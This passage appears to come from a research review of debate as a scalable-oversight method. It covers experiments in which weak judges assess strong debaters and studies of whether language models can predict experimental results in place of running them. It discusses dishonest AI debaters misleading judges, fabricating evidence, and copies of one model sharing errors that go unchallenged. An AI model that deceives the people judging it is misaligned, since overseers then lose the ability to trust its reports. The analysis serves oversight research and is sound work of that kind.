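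A judge who sees no quotes and still does better than chance is relying on the dishonest debater to lie badly. Khan and colleagues report that their models often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues saw a similar weakness in GPT-4 as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a person did. The models had also received training that encourages honesty, which a deceptive system might lack. Khan and colleagues accept that, without verified evidence, a debater could invent another version of the story and the judge would have no way to find out.

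Debate contributes more than the quotes themselves, because it also affects which quotes the judge sees. Each debater chooses quotes knowing that an opponent can reply with others. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story, more than the 3.5% revealed in debates, but their judges were less accurate. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an honest opponent would have had a reason to quote that evidence.

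Verifying a quote shows only that the words appear in the story, which may not help a judge choose between answers. In one example from Parrish and colleagues, the question is what an alien spaceship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Writers for both answers quote the same genuine line, which fits either one: the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters will be displeased.

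The writer arguing for the right answer adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quote can prove this, just as no inked pixel can prove that part of an image is blank. But the opponent can disprove it with a single quote, so the opponent's failure to produce one is evidence that none exists. The judge can rely on this evidence only if the opponent knows the story well and has enough space to reply.

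Judges also have to use the tool properly, and Khan and colleagues found that language models sometimes believed unverified quotes despite their instructions. Later work still uses the hidden-text design. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) adopts it on the grounds that a judge who can't see the text must decide only on the quality of the arguments. The test without quotes suggests that when debaters can quote, much of the judge's accuracy comes from the evidence.

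### The same judges with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether these results carry over to a gap in reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compares tasks in which only the debaters have a text with tasks in which the judge sees everything they see. The experiments used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The table shows how each judge did after a debate compared with answering alone. The second column covers tasks with a text hidden from the judge, and the third covers text-only tasks with nothing hidden.

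| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B is probably too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 is no weaker than the debaters. For those two, debate clearly helps when it brings out hidden information, but helps little or not at all when the judge needs only better reasoning. On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it could read the text itself.

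Judges were more accurate with stronger debaters on the tasks with a hidden text, but the debaters' strength made less difference when the judge could see everything. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge without the text depends more on what the debaters say. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that earlier experiments don't generalise to other protocols. They propose measuring how much a protocol favours agents that tell the truth over agents that deceive.

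GPQA, one of the nine datasets, consists of very hard science questions. In the ordinary version, the debaters and the judge see the same question. In the other version, the debaters also receive an expert's explanation of the right answer and can quote from it, which turns a gap in reasoning into a gap in information. A good enough scientist could work out the explanation without help, so it contains derivable facts. But once an expert has written it down, a debater can prove what it says by quoting it. This makes the judge's task much easier than evaluating the same reasoning without a trusted author.

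Kenton and colleagues also examined 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles that gave the judge every premise, so no further query would have helped. In eleven of these, the judge made a mistake in logic, often even though the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other twelve debates were about common misconceptions. Half of these questions were ambiguous, and only one required verified outside information to decide.

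Newer models do better when nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or visual logic puzzle, and another copy of it criticised or endorsed the solution. A weaker judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the solution was correct. In one pairing, the debater could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge 12.5%, so the gap in reasoning was large. The measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

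In three of five pairings, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points over a consultancy with no critic, although one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two, debate made no difference. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections by working through them. Where it didn't, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. For one judge, the share of reviewed correct verdicts that involved checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. A single critique achieved as much as a full debate.

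More computation can also help. *VeRA* (2026) compared debate with a single GPT-5.2 judge on 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. With debate, the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 55.1% to 92.5%, and wrongly rejected answers fell from 27.7 to 21.0 per run. But debate used up to 25 model calls per answer and the single judge used one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of arguing from the effect of using more computation. That distinction may not matter much in practice for a judge who already has the facts.

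### Judges with references and search results

Kenton and colleagues left the study of judges with tools, such as code execution, to future work. The more recent experiments that give judges documents or search results mostly concern fact-checking and don't involve two opposing debaters.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking an AI's factual claims with help from an AI assistant. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. This agrees with Khan and colleagues' result for quotes, even though the judges here were people and the sources were real. It also supports giving a judge the oracle's answers separately from anyone's interpretation of them.

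*JuryProbe* (2026) isolates the effect of a document in a different way. Three AI judges assess 600 claims in each of two groups, one named for numbers and the other for entities. They see each claim first alone and then with a trusted reference. The only other part of the procedure that changes is the question, which has to change because the judge decides whether the claim is true when there is no reference and whether it agrees with the reference when there is one. If the reference is wrong, a judge who answers the second question correctly will still be wrong about whether the claim is true.

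A search tool therefore gives a judge access to what people have recorded, which may be all she needs for a fact that somebody has measured well. Running code can add new results, but only about what the code does, so neither tool can give her a patient's blood measurements if nobody has tested the patient.

### A text that already exists

In every hidden-text experiment, somebody has already written the text and the debaters have read it. In QuALITY, the text is also an unusually good authority, because it determines what happened in the story. A quote from a drug trial shows only what the researchers reported. The patients' true condition may differ, and the software that verifies quotes cannot check it.

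The researchers also choose questions that a reader can answer from the text. Khan and colleagues kept only those that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. They needed this selection to score the judges reliably, but it excludes questions that remain open after reading the whole text, which are the ones for which a judge needs an experiment.

Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rely on evidence such as trusted sources, simulators or experimental data. They don't know how well their results would carry over to a debate that draws on a whole scientific literature, and they note that a model may have knowledge it can't cite. Even a debater who could cite the entire literature could not quote the result of an experiment that nobody has run. To model that situation with a story, researchers would have to withhold the ending from both debaters,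 who could then argue about it but not quote it.

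## How well prediction replaces a performed experiment

A debater can't quote the result of an experiment that nobody has run, but may be able to predict it. The protocols for noisy oracles depend on such predictions. How far the judge can rely on the predictions is an empirical question.

Researchers test how well prediction replaces an experiment by asking language models to predict the results of completed experiments. A model may have read the results during training, so researchers need to guard against this. Each study also needs a human baseline, since a low score means little if experts do no better.

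### Two early tests

BrainBench tests whether models can recognise the results of neuroscience studies. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result. People chose the version they thought was real. A language model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Experts whose self-rated knowledge of a topic was in the top fifth were right 66.2% of the time.

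Luo and colleagues checked for leaks by comparing how predictable each abstract was to a model with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but very predictable to the model has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones.

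Scoring well on BrainBench is easier than predicting an experiment's result, because the model is shown the true result and only has to choose it over an altered one. The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at the test. It is hard to tell how much of the skill is knowledge about brains and how much is the ability to recognize which sentences go together in an abstract.

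*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. Without being shown any results, GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of the survey. The difference between the simulated groups was the predicted effect. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended.

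However, correlation ignores scale. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the correlation would still be 1. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, so its predictions would help a judge decide which of two messages persuades more people, but not whether either is worth paying for.

### Forecasting AI research

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) considered BrainBench too easy because even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80% on it. They gave models descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of bypassing a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs appeared after the model's training data ended, and the system could search only for papers from before that date.

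Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, about the same as random guessing. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it reached 77%. On a harder set of 45 pairs, the system scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. Choosing the best expert on each topic in hindsight would have raised the human score to 60%.

The test best protected against leaks used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, which had taken expert researchers an average of 103 hours per idea to carry out. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The later paper *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat frontier models at this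 kind of forecast.

### Physics, biology, chemistry and materials

Predicting laboratory results from a description alone has proved much harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions based on recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Each question describes the set-up and what was measured, and models must predict the result as a choice, a number or a short explanation. All the experiments were published after March 2025, which the researchers say is later than the models' training data. They also switched off web search.

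The 15 models tested on SciPredict scored between 14% and 26%. Experts answering questions in their own subfields scored about 20%, and did worst in chemistry, at under 9%. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the best score has probably risen since. Part of the gap between scores on SciPredict and BrainBench comes from the form of the questions. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions and left the experiment unchanged, accuracy fell for almost every model.

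The experts also rated how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible and about 80% of the time on those they rated very feasible. So some results follow fairly closely from what is already known, others hardly at all, and experts can often tell which. The models couldn't tell, as their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever feasibility or confidence they reported. Their accuracy did rise with the experts' feasibility ratings, which suggests that those ratings reflected something about the questions themselves.

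Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a larger test, CUSP, from 4,760 scientific advances in eight fields. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when asked which of four approaches to a problem had worked, but 49% of the time when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date. None of the six models scored above 53% on these yes-or-no questions, and answering "no" to all of them would have scored 57%. The models' average accuracy on these questions ranged from 46% in materials science to 52% in medicine.

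The answers to these questions depend on what scientists study and publish as well as on nature. One question is whether, by December 2025, somebody will show that a certain type of opioid compound strengthens pain relief in mice without further slowing their breathing. GPT-5.4's answer was no, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. That answer may reflect the chance that somebody would run and publish the study more than the compound's effects.

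The low scores also can't be due only to the future being unknown, because GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, some of which it had presumably read about. So the test meant to measure forecasting also measured something else, such as how well the model recalls a finding or handles small changes in the wording of a claim.

### Nine tests for each binder

A design task avoids the problem of leaked results because nobody has made the molecule before. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind five target proteins. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The company Onava made 322 of the designs and detected binding in 35,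 or 10.9%.

If each design binds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected number of tests for one success is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1}=\frac1p=\frac{322}{35}\approx 9.2.$$

At the average success rate, a laboratory would need about 26 tests for a 95% chance of at least one binder. However, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists large differences between targets. The last column below is based on the assumption that Onava tested about 64 designs for each target.

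| Target | Designs that bound | Tests per success |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 3.6 |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 | 13 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 21 |
| TrkA | 1 | 64 |

Prediction did most of the searching here. A chain of 60 amino acids can have $20^{60}$, or about $10^{78}$, different sequences, and no laboratory could find a binder by trying them at random. The models' predictions were used to select the 322 candidates, but they could not also separate the 35 binders from the 287 failures. If they could have, OpenAI could have sent Onava only the 35. For someone who knows only the overall success rate, whether a given design binds is uncertain by about half a bit, and removing that uncertainty requires a test.

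The second round of tests began with antibodies that already bound to their targets. GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound, which is about 1.4 tests per success. With fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigns still bound. Changing a known binder is easier than inventing one, partly because earlier experiments have already shown that the original antibody binds.

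Better computer scores don't necessarily reduce the number of laboratory tests needed. On a computer benchmark for protein structures, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's strongest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised program. The original RFdiffusion paper reported that 19% of its designs bound in the laboratory, or about five tests per success. That figure comes from a separate experiment, so it doesn't settle which system is better. In an account of earlier work with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI warned that computer evaluations of protein models are often of limited value because an improvement may not carry over to the real world.

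Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. A candidate must be stable, have the right biological effect, not interfere with other proteins and be safe. If one binder in five met all of these further requirements, a usable protein would take about 46 designs. Most of the later tests are also slower and more expensive than the binding test.

### Attempts and problems

In mathematics, a machine can check an answer as well as search for it. One example is Anthropic's computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, from the same month as the protein designs. The theorem follows from definitions that mathematicians already had, so finding the proof took computation but no measurement. Once the proof is written in a formal language, a program can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that doesn't require an experiment.

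Comparing such successes with the figure of 11% doesn't show that AI is much better at mathematics than at biology, because the two success rates count different things. The protein figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded, including the 287 failures in the total, while results in mathematics usually count problems. If a system writes a thousand faulty proofs of a theorem and then a correct one, the checker rejects the first thousand and the theorem counts as proved. Counted the same way, the protein experiment succeeded on all five targets.

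The tasks were also chosen differently. OpenAI fixed the five targets and reported every design that Onava tested, while a list of famous theorems leaves out the problems where the same methods made no progress. "Success" also means less for a protein that binds than for a theorem with a proof, since the protein may still be useless.

The more important difference is that a wrong proof uses up only some computing time, while a wrong protein has to be made and tested before anyone knows it is wrong. A system that writes proofs can therefore succeed with a very low success rate per attempt if it can keep trying. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, a mathematician could check a thousand times as many proofs for the same money, but a laboratory with the same hit rate would still need nine tests for each binder.

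### Three reasons for a wrong prediction

A prediction can fail because the predictor did too little with the information it had, because it lacked information that somebody could have collected, or because the outcome was partly random. Luo and colleagues illustrate the last two causes with a table tennis fan who predicts the next set. The fan may not know the players well, and a breeze may catch the ball. The distinction between missing information and randomness depends on what one can measure, since a fan with a good enough wind gauge could treat part of the breeze as missing information.

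A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the three. An experimenter has to change one of them and hold the others fixed.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computation | Give the model more time to reason about the same information | Predictions improve |
| Too little data | Give the model more relevant records and the same time | Predictions improve |
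| Randomness | Repeat the experiment under the same recorded conditions | The results disagree with each other |

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the first two comparisons in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They asked a model to predict how much various changes to a training recipe would improve a small language model. They had already run the experiments but withheld the results from the model. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the changes matches the real one. Raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648. Adding records of earlier experiments, with effort still at the lowest setting, increased it from 0.609 to 0.892.

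So the bottleneck in this case was mostly data. There was no human baseline, but two standard statistical methods working from the same records did worse than a language model. The prediction saved later experiments by drawing on 320 records of earlier ones, which would have taken about 5,700 hours of GPU time at the average for these experiments.

Predicting from past results without reasoning about them can also mislead. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a method that averaged similar records predicted that a change to the optimizer would help, because it had helped in most of the other training set-ups. The change made the model worse. The new set-up already used that optimizer, which the averaging method did not take into account. The language model predicted the result almost exactly without any records.

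SciPredict provides similar but less clear evidence. Background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When models wrote their own background notes, which adds computation but no data, accuracy usually fell. But models also did better when given notes that included facts they demonstrably already knew, so some of their mistakes must have come from failing to use their existing knowledge.

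Wu and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from forecasting by giving models web search, first limited to pages from before their training cutoff and then without limits. They call the gain from limited search the "knowledge gap" and the further gain from unlimited search the "forecasting gap". For GPT-5.4's predictions of dates, the knowledge gap was 0.07 and the forecasting gap was 0.44. But a model with unlimited search can look up the answer, so the forecasting gap includes the effects of poor reasoning, data that nobody had yet collected, and chance. Its size doesn't show how much each contributes.

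Their human study is more useful for this purpose. People given the same evidence as GPT-4o about 100 advances in AI answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. If nobody recognised the advances, the evidence supported better predictions than GPT-4o made. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the participants answered after many of the advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but couldn't be sure they did.

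The third comparison requires repeated experiments. Suppose researchers run each of many yes-or-no experiments twice, independently, and the two results agree in a share $a$ of cases. Then even a predictor with unlimited computation, given the same description of each experiment, can be right on average at most

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

of the time. If 90% of the pairs agree, the ceiling is about 95%. If only 58% agree, it is 70%, and a model that scores 68% has almost nothing left to gain from thinking harder. BrainBench, SciPredict and CUSP take their answers from published papers, most of which report an experiment once, so nobody knows how close the models are to the ceiling. Some of the published results may also be wrong, and a model that correctly doubted them would lose marks.

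### What the judge gets from a prediction

Suppose Alice predicts that a new protein won't bind, and the judge accepts this without a test. If the protein comes from a batch like OpenAI's, Alice will be right 89% of the time. She would be just as accurate if she predicted this for all 322 designs, but she would never find a binder. Overall accuracy can be high when successes are rare, so a judge checking a predictor should look separately at the cases where it predicted a success.

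A judge can't treat agreement between the debaters as a measurement either. In the protocol for noisy oracles, she runs an experiment only after a challenge. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, they will tend to make the same wrong predictions, and neither will challenge them. Different models also share many of their mistakes. On BrainBench, the difficulty of each item for one model had an average correlation of 0.75 with its difficulty for another model, compared with 0.15 between a model and the human experts. The theorems assume that the honest debater doesn't make such mistakes.

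She can test that assumption by checking a random sample of the unchallenged predictions against measurements. If she checks 100 and all are right, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such predictions are wrong. This holds only for the kinds of question she sampled.

Whether a prediction is good enough then depends on the stakes. Let $c$ be the probability that it is right, $m$ the cost of a measurement that would settle the matter, and $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Measuring is worth the cost when

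$$(1-c)\,L>m.$$

The experts' accuracy was $c=0.8$ on the SciPredict questions they thought most predictable. At that accuracy, if a mistake would cost \$1 million, the judge is justified in spending up to \$200,000 on the experiment. This calculation needs a trustworthy value of $c$, which the models' own confidence didn't provide in SciPredict. The experts' ratings of how feasible each prediction was did better, so the judge could ask experts to sort the questions before the debate begins and run experiments only for those they think nobody can answer without one.
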